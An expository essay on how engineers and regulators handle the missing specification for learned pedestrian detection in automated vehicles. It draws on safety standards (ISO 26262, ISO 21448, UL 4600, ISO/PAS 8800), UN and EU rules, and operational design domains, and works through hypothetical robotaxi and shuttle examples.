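# Datasets, simulators and scenario libraries as implicit specifications for learned perception

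## What a specification is, and why learned perception lacks one

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, against which engineers can check its behavior. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets its specification on every input, and chip designers use it routinely. Automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task within stated limits, depend on a perception component that turns sensor data into a description of the road and the objects on it. This component does not fit the practice of formal verification because nobody has managed to write down what the correct description would be for every possible camera image. Developers train it on labeled examples instead. To argue that it is safe, they use substitutes for the missing specification, such as the labeled examples themselves, collections of traffic situations,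 or simulators.

### A question with three inputs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as checking whether a model S of the system, placed in a model E of its environment, satisfies a property Φ that the system should have. A verification tool returns yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which Φ fails. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes the same question as E, M ⊨ P, with M for the system, P for the property and ⊨ for "satisfies". Verification needs a property to check, and if engineers choose the wrong one, the system may satisfy it and still do harm.

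For a sorting routine, Φ fits in one line. For every input list x, the output list y must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as x, each occurring the same number of times. This determines the right answer for infinitely many lists. Without the second condition, a routine that always returned an empty list would pass, but anyone who reads the line can spot the omission. The same specification applies whether a person wrote the routine or a neural network learned it, so learning is not in itself the obstacle. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, count networks trained to sort among the cases where ordinary program specifications still apply.

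A more serious example is ACAS-Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that takes in data about a nearby intruder and puts out steering commands. A requirement on it might have the form "whenever the intruder's distance is below this bound and its bearing lies between these two angles, the command must be a turn", which is a set of inequalities between numbers. One research team built ACAS-Xu as a neural network and proved several such properties of it. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that this was possible because the network receives the intruder's position from the aircraft's sensors and from communication with ground operators, so it never has to find another aircraft in a picture.

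### Where perception sits in a driving system

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) divides a highly automated driving system into sensing, understanding, decision and action. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) provide raw data. Perception uses these data to locate the car and identify nearby road users, and a prediction step estimates what those road users will do next. Planning then chooses a path, and the brakes, engine and steering carry it out.

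By the time planning starts, perception has reduced the pedestrian to a position and a speed, so the planner is in roughly the situation of ACAS-Xu. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*. They write that one can typically give a precise mathematical statement of what a learned control module should do, but not of what a perception module should do. A proof that the planner avoids every pedestrian on its list doesn't cover a pedestrian that perception left off.

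Burton and colleagues give an invented but realistic example of this. A network assigns an 83% probability to a pedestrian being in one part of a video frame. In the next frame, which a human cannot distinguish from the first, it assigns the same object a 26% probability of being a person and 67% of being a road sign.

### Why nobody can write down Φ for a pedestrian detector

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry consider a module that tells humans from other objects and ask, "What is the specification for such a module?" They answer that writing one is hard and may be impossible for tasks that amount to a version of the Turing test, where human judgment is the standard of success.

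Girard-Satabin and colleagues spell out why. The property one wants is that, for any image containing pedestrians, in any weather and from any camera angle, the system detects all of them. The sentence begins by quantifying over the images that contain pedestrians, so it needs a description of that set. Any grid of color values is technically an image. At 1000 by 600 pixels, with three color values per pixel and 256 levels for each, there are 256^1,800,000 of them, a number more than four million digits long. Hardly any of these grids look like a street, and no formula picks out the ones that do. Suppose, though, that somebody hands over one particular street image. To check the detector's output on it, one has to know whether it shows any pedestrians and where they are. A program that could extract this from the pixels without error would already be the perfect detector. Girard-Satabin and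 colleagues write what is left as a formula with holes in it:

∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x))

Here f is the network and x the image. Both the set of images and the property are blanks.

The step about the perfect detector shows only that specifying pedestrian detection is no easier than doing it, whereas a sorted list can be defined without a method for sorting. It doesn't show that a specification that doubles as a solution is absurd, since engineers sometimes use a slow, trusted program as the standard for a fast one. The step also leaves out people, who can look at an image and usually say correctly where the pedestrians are. But they give an answer for one image at a time, and a proof needs a statement that covers all images.

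Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try to write a partial specification in rules for a classifier that decides whether a pedestrian is present. Their sufficient condition is that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing. Their necessary condition is that it is under 8 feet tall. A person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian but fails the sufficient condition. A mannequin in a shop window meets that condition without being a pedestrian, so they also consider rules about context. They say the two conditions hold only with high likelihood. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had earlier set the height limit at 9 feet, and the concept of a pedestrian gives no basis for choosing between the two figures.

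Such rules have a deeper problem, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The first condition is easy to write in formal logic as "there exist a leg, another leg, a torso and so on, and they are connected." But "leg" and "torso" are no better defined in terms of pixels than "pedestrian" was. Checking the rule against an image requires a leg detector, which in turn needs a specification of legs. One solution they discuss is to describe the body as a flexible wire-frame figure and fit it to the image, but such models still learn partly from examples.

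Rules can also specify how the output should respond to a change in the input. If g shifts the content of an image I one pixel to the right, then a pedestrian classifier F should satisfy F(g(I)) = F(I). This rule is exact and covers an unlimited number of images, but a classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" also satisfies it.

All of this makes a strong case that nobody has a complete specification and that the obvious routes to one fail. It does not prove that none can exist, and most of these authors hedge on the point. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still starts from the observation that "we do not have specifications for the ML modules". It works instead with a "perception contract", which assigns to each true state of the vehicle a set of outputs that the perception component may produce in that state. Given such a contract, one can prove that a car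 stays in its lane. Users check empirically, on recorded data, whether the real component satisfies the contract.

### A gap in the chain of requirements

Engineers in the car industry described this problem soon after ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, appeared in November 2011. The standard assumes that developers refine each safety goal into more and more detailed requirements, down to the code, and then test each level against the requirements above it. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the certification company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, argues that this chain of requirements is incomplete for object recognition. Developers know that every object belongs to some class, but they have only samples, so they pick a general-purpose function with adjustable parameters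 and tune it until it fits them. Tests can then show that the general-purpose function runs as programmed and that the tuned version handles the samples correctly, but neither result shows that the system meets the safety goal. Spanfelner and colleagues note that even thousands of hours of classified driving video cover a very small part of all possible driving situations.

They distinguish this from an ordinary bad specification. Airbag designers define an accident as a certain acceleration in a certain direction. In one court case, a pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag fired, and a crash followed. That specification was too simple, but it existed before the system did, and engineers could have examined it in advance. With samples alone, engineers cannot estimate, even in theory, what is missing.

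Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the software methods recommended by ISO 26262 can't be used without a specification, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. About half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable, even if engineers can read and understand the implementation. This is a rough measure because it doesn't account for how much each method contributes to safety.

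Burton and colleagues use the term *semantic gap*, taken from earlier work, for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its explicit specification says. They trace the gap to surroundings too varied and changeable to describe in full, the complexity of the system itself, and the handover of decisions that people used to make. The term covers requirements such as lawful and considerate driving as well as the trouble with pedestrians. Perception is an especially clear example of what they call a "no free lunch" effect. Machine learning postpones the difficulty, because training does not require anyone to write rules, but somebody must later demonstrate that the learned behavior matches an intention that nobody wrote down.

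### What practitioners do about it

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build these systems at five companies about how they handle requirements. They held seven interviews, most of them in groups, between December 2021 and April 2022. Breaking requirements down into smaller ones came up in every interview, and 90% of participants discussed it. One described the traditional approach, in which engineers start from a limit such as one collision in a billion hours and divide it among the parts of the system. Another thought this hopeless for automated driving and said it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". A third asked whether a detector that finds every object would be good enough if half of its detections were false. A fourth said that classical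 methods still work for the parts outside the automated driving software. The methods failed for the learned components, which is roughly where Spanfelner and colleagues had found the gap a decade earlier.

The participants mostly use scenarios instead, which describe how a traffic situation develops, and operational design domains (ODDs), which set out the roads, weather, light and other conditions a system is designed for. Teams often reverse the usual order of work. One participant's team derives its requirements from a database of recorded scenarios, and another's starts with a rough set and finds out through road testing "exactly how we want to behave". It is hard to know when there are enough scenarios. A participant who wanted to cover child pedestrians could not say what the space of such cases was, or whether to divide it by the size of the child in the image, by the surroundings,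 or by something else.

The study is small and recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and the researchers' own contacts, so its percentages are weak evidence about the industry at large. However, few new themes emerged after the fifth interview, and the participants ranged from engineers working for data annotators to safety specialists, so the complaint is less likely to be confined to one job or company.

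### Implicit and surrogate specifications

Marko and colleagues write that, intuitively, perception should detect all the elements that affect control decisions and nothing else, and that the training data form "an implicit specification" of this requirement. They add that neither the requirement nor the data are mathematically precise. An implicit specification is an artifact that in practice determines what counts as correct without stating it as a rule. A participant in Habibullah and colleagues' study described annotators who had to label whether a vehicle was in the car's own lane but did not know what to do when somebody was changing lanes. Whatever label they chose became the right answer for training and testing, although nobody had decided on a rule.

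A surrogate specification is a precise, checkable property that stands in for the correctness property nobody can state. The best-known example is local robustness, which requires a network to give the same answer for every image within a small mathematical distance of a given one. Engineers can prove this for some networks, but a detector that reports an empty road for every input would also pass. A surrogate covers every input in its range but may have little to do with seeing correctly. An implicit specification, such as a dataset, does concern pedestrians, but it doesn't cover cases that its makers did not include.

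For learned models, Wing proposes replacing E, M ⊨ P with D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for the data, including unseen data. The property P needs to hold only for data distributions that occur in the real world. Somebody therefore has to specify those distributions, and Wing asks how anyone could trust that specification.

Several kinds of substitute are used in practice. Labeled datasets, scenario libraries and simulators are implicit specifications, although a simulator also records where it places each pedestrian, which allows exact statements about the images it can generate. An ODD is explicit, but it describes where perception has to work without defining what counts as working. Requirements on the whole vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object, specify the car's behavior but are only surrogates for a specification of its perception component. Robustness to small image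 changes is another surrogate, as is coverage, which measures how much of the input space the data represent. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommends accepting coverage instead when a complete set of requirements is out of reach.

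## How automotive safety standards work without a perception specification

Carmakers follow safety standards that let them build automated driving systems without first specifying what counts as a "pedestrian". ISO 26262, the oldest of these standards, assumes that engineers can write the requirements down. The newer ones treat gaps in the requirements as a source of risk, and developers have to estimate that risk, reduce it and justify what remains.

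### Faults, and what ISO 26262 leaves out

ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list hazards at the level of the whole vehicle and rate each one for how badly people could be injured (severity, S1 to S3), how often the situation arises (exposure, E1 to E4) and how hard it is for people to avert the harm (controllability, C1 to C3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 puts the hazard at D, the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), 9 at C, 8 at B and 7 at A. Lower sums are labelled QM, for quality management, and count as non-critical. An airbag that fires unprompted is a D hazard, and the loss of both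 rear lights is an A.

The standard then sets out how to prevent and control random hardware failures and systematic ones, such as design errors. If a memory error makes a detector miss a pedestrian, ISO 26262 applies. But if the detector misses the same pedestrian because its training images contained few people in similar light, no part has broken and the software runs as built. It is hard to call the miss a design error, because an error is a departure from a requirement, and no requirement was precise enough to depart from. The introduction to ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), gives "the inability of the function to correctly perceive the environment" as one way a system free of faults can still be dangerous.

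An ISO 26262 rating can even draw attention away from such a weakness. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analyze a driver assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. If its perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers let go where they still need to steer. Under ISO 26262, they rated unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they found a hazard of severity S2 and controllability C2 in the same feature. They did the analysis on paper and assumed that the remaining risk is too high. Still, they report that companies often exempt QM-rated AI components, which can include perception software, from rigorous safety evaluation.

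### ISO 21448, followed with one weak detector

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are either insufficiencies of specification, where the developers' description of what the vehicle or one of its parts should do is incomplete or wrong, or performance insufficiencies, where a part does not perform well enough.

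Neither does harm by itself. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard's chain of causes: a triggering condition activates the insufficiency, the component produces a wrong output, and the vehicle may then behave hazardously. The paper's example is a network that encounters a type of stop sign absent from its training data. The car may drive on if the network fails to recognize the sign, but if the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, the car stops despite the wrong output.

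The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behavior. Known scenarios that are not hazardous need no further work. Developers change the system to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, and they try to discover the unknown hazardous ones. Unknown scenarios that are not hazardous matter little, but nobody can tell them apart from the hazardous ones before finding them.

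A hypothetical robotaxi drives in a city by day and detects pedestrians with cameras. When the sun is low ahead of the car, its detector often misses people on crossings, but the team does not know this at first. Under ISO 21448, the team would take the following steps.

The team begins by specifying what the car should do, which sensors it uses, and the ODD it operates in. In this case the ODD specifies "daylight", which includes early mornings. The team then identifies hazards, such as the car not braking for a pedestrian on a crossing. Someone could die and there is no driver to step in, so the team has to set a criterion for how much risk may remain. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for choosing this criterion, including that the new system must be at least as good overall as what it replaces and that the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

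The team then searches for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. An engineer who knows that glare degrades camera images sorts the training images by time of day and finds few with a low sun. Tests confirm that the detector responds weakly to backlit people, and the scenario moves from unknown to known. The weak response is the functional insufficiency, and low sun is the triggering condition.

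If the requirements mentioned glare and the detector still fails in it, the detector's performance is insufficient. If they only said "detect pedestrians in daylight", the specification could equally be called insufficient. For hand-written software, reading the requirements usually settles which it is. For a learned detector, the training images serve as much of the specification, so their lack of backlit pedestrians is both a gap in the specification and the reason for the poor performance. ISO 21448 covers both forms of insufficiency, so the team can proceed without choosing between them.

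The team can reduce the risk by modifying the system, either by adding radar or by retraining the detector on backlit scenes. It can also restrict the function so that the car slows down or avoids certain streets when the sun is low. The standard also lists handing control to a person, but this car has no driver. After any of these changes, the team updates the specification and repeats the analysis. To choose the right change, it has to know why the detector misses people. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the same wrong output can have very different triggers that need different remedies. For example, if the detector also misses people in wheelchairs because it has seen too few of them, training it on images of glare will not fix that.

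Before testing, the team turns the overall risk criterion into targets for classes of scenario. Suppose it accepts one struck pedestrian per 100 million kilometers and assigns a tenth of that risk to driving in low sun, or one per billion kilometers. If 2% of all driving takes place in low sun, a billion kilometers include 20 million low-sun kilometers. If a pedestrian crosses in front of the car once in every 1,000 of these, the car may fail in at most one of 20,000 such encounters. These figures are made up, but a real team needs figures of the same kind, and each is an estimate with its own error.

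Verification covers the known scenarios. The team tests sensing, planning and braking separately, then tests the whole car. For the sensing test, the team records crossings in low sun and compares the detector's output with human annotators' labels. The risk target therefore depends on what the annotators count as a pedestrian.

Validation deals with scenarios nobody has thought of. The team might drive for months in ordinary traffic, without choosing the situations, and look for surprises. Suppose it finds that the detector also fails with the sun behind the car, when a wet road or a glass building front reflects the light. The team adds this scenario to the known ones and modifies the system. Once surprises are rare enough, the team estimates the risk from the scenarios still undiscovered and judges it acceptable. Test driving can support such an estimate only to the extent that the statistics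 allow, and the distances required can be very large.

Release depends on the combined residual risk from known and unknown scenarios. The developer has to show that the remaining risk from the detector's errors is tolerable, not that the detector is correct. The standard also calls for field monitoring after release to check the risk estimate and identify new risks as the surroundings change.

With this procedure, a team discovers the missing specification piece by piece. Every scenario that moves from unknown to known adds to the description of what the detector must handle, but the description is never complete. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch consider it practically impossible to determine every property of the world that matters to perception. They conclude that a gap will always remain between the data a team has collected and the conditions its cars will meet, and that the team must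 argue that this gap contributes little risk.

Training can also produce a detector with a good average score and a dangerous weakness. Abrecht and colleagues note that the usual training methods weight every example equally, whereas safety engineers weight errors by the harm they can do. For example, failing only on backlit crossings may barely lower a detector's overall score.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

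Somebody has to combine the tests and estimates from this process into a judgment that the car is safe. The usual way to do this is a safety case, a structured argument made up of claims about what is supposed to be true, evidence in the form of test results, analyses and records, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

For the robotaxi, one claim might be that the car brakes for pedestrians in low sun reliably enough to meet its target. The argument could be that glare does not affect radar, so radar will detect a person the camera misses, and that the planner brakes if either sensor detects one. The evidence would include test drives and a study of how often both sensors miss the same person. A reviewer can challenge the specific assumption that radar will detect a person the camera misses. If radar has trouble separating people from parked cars, and crossings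 are often next to parked cars, both sensors may well miss the same person.

UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, sets out what a safety case for them must address. Underwriters Laboratories issued the third edition in March 2023. For perception, the developer must argue credibly that the vehicle will find and correctly classify the relevant objects while it stays within its operational design domain (UL, 2023). The standard doesn't require particular sensors, such as lidar, or a set number of test miles. The developer must argue that its combination of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and road testing is good enough, and must do so again for every software update.

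Much of the standard's practical content is in its prompt lists, which name topics that a safety case should consider. Developers may leave out topics that don't apply to their vehicle. According to the scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the lists are non-exhaustive and design teams are expected to add to them. The statement also describes the requirements as a whole as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A team could therefore respond to every prompt and still overlook the wet road that reflects the sun.

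*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for systems that perform the whole driving task, and that UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 fill the gap. ISO 21448's stated scope does include such systems. UL 4600 adds a structure for showing how the results of the other standards support a conclusion about the vehicle as a whole. Neither UL 4600 nor ISO 21448 specifies which objects are relevant or what counts as detecting one. The developer proposes an answer, and an assessor decides whether the argument for it is credible.

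### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In December 2024 ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. While ISO 21448 starts from the vehicle, ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on the AI elements inside it and on how their wrong outputs lead to unsafe behavior. It deals mainly with machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

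The clause on deriving safety requirements for AI systems bears most directly on the missing specification. It contains a general workflow, followed by topics for supervised learning (training on labeled examples), including refining the definition of the input space, restricting how often wrong outputs occur, and choosing metrics and thresholds. Separate clauses cover datasets and the assurance argument, including the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative reasoning.

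In the robotaxi's case, a machine learning engineer can't test a detector against the requirement to brake for pedestrians. The team might refine it into a requirement that the detector report a person within three video frames in at least 99% of cases when the person is between 5 and 40 meters away and at least half visible, and the sun is ahead of the car and less than 10 degrees above the horizon. This version replaces "all images" with specific conditions for distance, visibility and the position of the sun, and "detects" with a rate and a time limit. Engineers can check this requirement and see what it leaves out, such as sunlight reflected from behind.

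It is still not a specification in the sense of formal verification, because it allows errors in an unspecified 1% of cases and does not define "people" in terms of pixels. The 99% is also only a guess unless the team can show how that rate, together with the radar and the planner, leads to one failure in 20,000 encounters.

### The rules in 2026

ISO has marked both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. The second edition of ISO 21448 has been a working draft since July 3, 2026, when ISO began a study of it. Meanwhile, regulators have made the safety case central to international vehicle law.

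On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that require an authority to approve a vehicle type before it is sold and that recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has much the same technical content but is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada may write into their own law. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a July 30 notice (United Nations, 2026), the parties have six months to object, and the regulation will not take effect if more than one-fifth of them do.

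The UN Regulation and the GTR on automated driving systems both require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, and monitor and report its vehicles' performance on the road. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the benchmark as being at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

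The requirement on perception is correspondingly broad. Law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the January draft of the global regulation: the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. The draft gave no numbers for this requirement. Experts were still disputing what "relevant" covers in May, when they considered a proposal to include animals in the definition of other road users. The draft already described animal behavior in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a driving system would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to a later meeting.

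The European Union had chosen a more concrete approach four years earlier. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles for three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a set area, driving fixed routes between hubs, and automated valet parking. According to its preamble, the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use. The minimum set of scenarios includes lane changes, turning and crossing, emergency maneuvers, and pedestrians or cyclists crossing the road. Because the systems are complex, the regulation supplements the tests with documentation from the manufacturer, including a safety management system and a safety concept that the authority assesses. It also adopts the idea behind ISO 21448, which it calls "operational safety", and gives false and missed detections as its example. The EU and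 UN rules therefore differ mostly in emphasis. The EU requires scenarios such as a pedestrian crossing the road, whereas under the UN rules regulators audit whether the manufacturer's own scenario analysis covers the conditions it should have foreseen.

A regulation that names its tests must still specify what the system has to see, as an EU amendment of March 2026 on automated valet parking (AVP) illustrates. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), testers place the "smallest relevant object" at eight kinds of location, for example behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the car must stop for it. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the object, which the regulation defines as "the smallest vulnerable road user that the AVP feature is able to detect". Read literally, this means that a system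 that can't see toddlers would be tested with a larger object. Two other provisions reduce this problem. The car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, whatever their size, and the authority may demand further tests.

Newer end-to-end driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, could make all of these rules harder to apply. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN drafting group look into these systems. In its paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, Japan cites the difficulty of seeing how such a model decides and of finding the cause of an accident. The model may never produce a list of pedestrians to compare with labels, in which case even the refined requirement for the robotaxi's detector would have nothing to apply to.

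### Conformity and performance

A manufacturer can follow every step of a process standard and still build a detector that performs poorly. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organization, raised a similar objection when the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments on the draft global regulation. It wrote that comparison with a hypothetical careful driver is not enough without objective criteria for manufacturers and the agency to judge compliance. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports warned that without independent evaluation, the safety case could become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. The organization also cited its December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% of whom strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles.

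The standards' defenders reply that fixed technical requirements would be premature and soon out of date. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to UL 4600, explains that the standard provides a way to judge whether a developer has credibly explained why its vehicle is safe. An independent assessor has to check the safety case. Consumer Reports accepts part of this reasoning and praises the draft for requiring both a safety management system and a safety case, since software keeps changing after any single approval.

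This answers the demand for a fixed checklist well, but it is less convincing on the worry about performance. The assessor under UL 4600 may work for the developer, mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, and need not make its contents public. A sound audit establishes that an argument about backlit pedestrians exists and refers to real test results. Technical experts, who may be the developer's own, judge whether those results are good enough. The UN rules are stricter because an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case and can ask for more tests, but that reviewer also has no required performance figure to compare the detector with.

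A vision test would supply such a figure, but somebody would have to choose the scenes and the right answers, which would make the test another implicit specification. Manufacturers could tune their detectors to it, and a pass would be weak evidence of performance on other scenes. Unlike a safety case, though, the test would give every manufacturer the same scenes, and a failure would be hard to dispute. Regulators could require both a vision test and a safety case.

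The most direct evidence of performance comes from cars already on the road, which is why the UN rules require monitoring and reporting after deployment. Consumer Reports asks that these reports include the miles driven with the system engaged, because a crash count means little without them. It also asks that they state whether the car was outside its ODD during a crash, which is possible to determine only if the manufacturer has described the ODD precisely enough.

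## Operational design domains as statements of where perception must work

Programmers often split a specification into a precondition, which describes the inputs a program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes the outputs it must produce for them. An operational design domain (ODD) is a precondition for a driving system, and so for its perception, but it does not include a postcondition. A developer who reads an ODD that includes daylight and pedestrians learns that the detector will encounter pedestrians in daylight, but not what it must report about them.

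Girard-Satabin and colleagues' formula has two blanks, one for the set of images and one for the property of the output. An ODD narrows down the set of images, although it describes streets and weather rather than pixels, but it doesn't specify the property of the output.

### How engineers write an ODD

The international standard for this task is ISO 34503, published in August 2023 as ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Specification for operational design domain* (2023). The draft that preceded it, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), divides operating conditions into three groups. Scenery elements stay in place and include lanes, junctions, signs and temporary road structures. Environmental conditions include rain, snow, wind, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the vehicle itself.

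Under the draft, an ODD that includes a general attribute also includes everything beneath it. Permitting "rainfall" therefore permits a cloudburst, and a developer whose system can handle only light rain has to write "less than 2.5 mm per hour". Attributes can depend on each other; in one of the draft's examples, a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also involve time, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. Whoever writes the ODD must provide an objective way to measure each attribute.

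Computers need a stricter notation. ASAM (2025), a car-industry standards association, released version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD format in April of that year. Engineers can use it to write rules that include or exclude conditions, either in a spreadsheet or in YAML, a human-readable text format. It can also describe a vehicle's current conditions, so that software can compare them with the rules.

*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) automates this comparison. The tool translates an ODD and a current situation from YAML into logic and passes both to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. In the paper's example, a parking assistant may operate if the parking area is more than 12 meters long and lies on a curve. It may not operate if the surface has puddles or snow and the area is also on the shoulder or partly in the car's lane.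 The solver rejects a snowy space on the shoulder but would accept the same conditions in other locations. In tests with up to 5,000 situations, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, even for an ODD with 1,000 variables.

Checking the logic is therefore easy, but the result depends on what the car reports. In the published example, the solver searches for any values that make all the statements true. If the car didn't report the road surface, the solver could fill in a dry one and accept the situation. An engineer can prevent this by requiring a value for every attribute, but that doesn't help if the car reports a dry surface when there is snow on the road.

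### An example ODD for a shuttle

The following ODD is for an imaginary shuttle that carries passengers around a town center. The notation is simplified from *VeriODD*. The shuttle may operate only if every condition in the first block holds and none in the second does.

```
shuttle_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type: residential_street or bus_lane
    lane_width: >= 3 m
    light: daylight
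    rainfall: < 2.5 mm/h
    surface: dry or wet
    traffic: car, bus, cyclist, pedestrian
    shuttle_speed: <= 25 km/h
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    roadworks: true
    rainfall > 0 mm/h AND shuttle_speed > 15 km/h
```

In November, wet leaves cover one of the streets. The ODD permits a wet surface, but the leaves hide the lane markings and lengthen the braking distance. If "leaf-covered" counts as a separate surface type, the shuttle has to stop, because the ODD lists only dry and wet surfaces. If the leaves count as something lying on a wet surface, it may continue. The ISO draft allows developers to extend the taxonomy, so the team could add an attribute for the share of the lane that leaves cover, but only if someone thinks of leaves first.

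A shuttle's operational design domain (ODD) may include pedestrians without defining the word. If a person dressed as a bear steps off the curb during carnival and counts as a pedestrian, the shuttle is inside its ODD and has to cope. But if "pedestrian" means whatever the detector learned to recognize, and it never learned to recognize people in bear costumes, the shuttle left its ODD when that person stepped into the road. After a collision, the developer could then argue that the system wasn't designed for this case. To settle whether it was, the ODD would have to specify what counts as a pedestrian.

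Then a utility crew opens a manhole and closes half a lane with two cones. This might not count as roadworks. The lane is still 3.2 meters wide between its painted lines, but only 1.6 meters are free. The team can fix this problem by defining lane width as free width, but the shuttle must then measure it with its cameras or laser scanners.

ISO's committee concedes in the draft that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet where it is deployed, so it asks for objective boundaries and a fallback maneuver for when the vehicle crosses one.

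United Nations experts found that ODDs also omit traffic behavior while drafting guidance for the new UN rules on automated driving. The draft guidance covers ODD definition in detail but adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under one passage, a manufacturer that wants to operate in a new area might not have to change the ODD if the area falls within the ODD's existing bounds and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. It would have to amend the safety case, though, if traffic laws or behavior differ from those it has shown the system can comply with (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, had proposed adding "behaviour" to this passage because an ODD does not define traffic behavior (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

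The shuttle could thus move from a town where people wait for the green light to one where they cross between parked cars, and still meet every condition in its ODD. Its detector would have to find many more half-hidden people. A vehicle can therefore be within its ODD but in traffic where nobody has shown it to be safe.

The UN working party on automated vehicles reviewed a revised version of the guidance in September 2026 and asked for it to be submitted for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The experts have left a common taxonomy for describing ODDs to later work.

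### Noticing that the vehicle has left its ODD

A precondition is useful only if someone checks it. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the current conditions, as the vehicle's sensors measure them, satisfy the ODD. Under the ISO draft, the vehicle is expected to forecast an approaching ODD boundary early enough to hand over to a person, switch to a reduced mode or bring itself to a safe state. But the draft does not cover monitoring requirements for individual attributes, and *Formalization* describes the measurement techniques as largely unstandardized.

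Some conditions in the shuttle's ODD are simple to monitor. Satellite positioning and a map give the road type, a clock and a light sensor establish daylight, and a rain gauge measures rain. None of these depends on the pedestrian detector. For roadworks, free lane width and the kinds of traffic present, the shuttle has to rely on perception. It must recognize roadworks to stay out of them, so its perception has to work outside the ODD. Yet a team that has excluded roadworks has less reason to collect training images of them.

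Fog is a worse case of the same difficulty. A detector that misses every pedestrian in thick fog outputs an empty list, just as it would for an empty street. A second network that estimates visibility from the same camera images may also have been trained without any fog this thick.

Monitoring can still work, because noticing fog is easier than finding people in it. The shuttle could check whether its camera can still detect a church tower at a known distance, or the operator could consult a weather service. During trials, the ISO draft allows a safety operator or dispatcher to do the monitoring. These methods work only for conditions the team has identified in advance, so they would not help with the bear.

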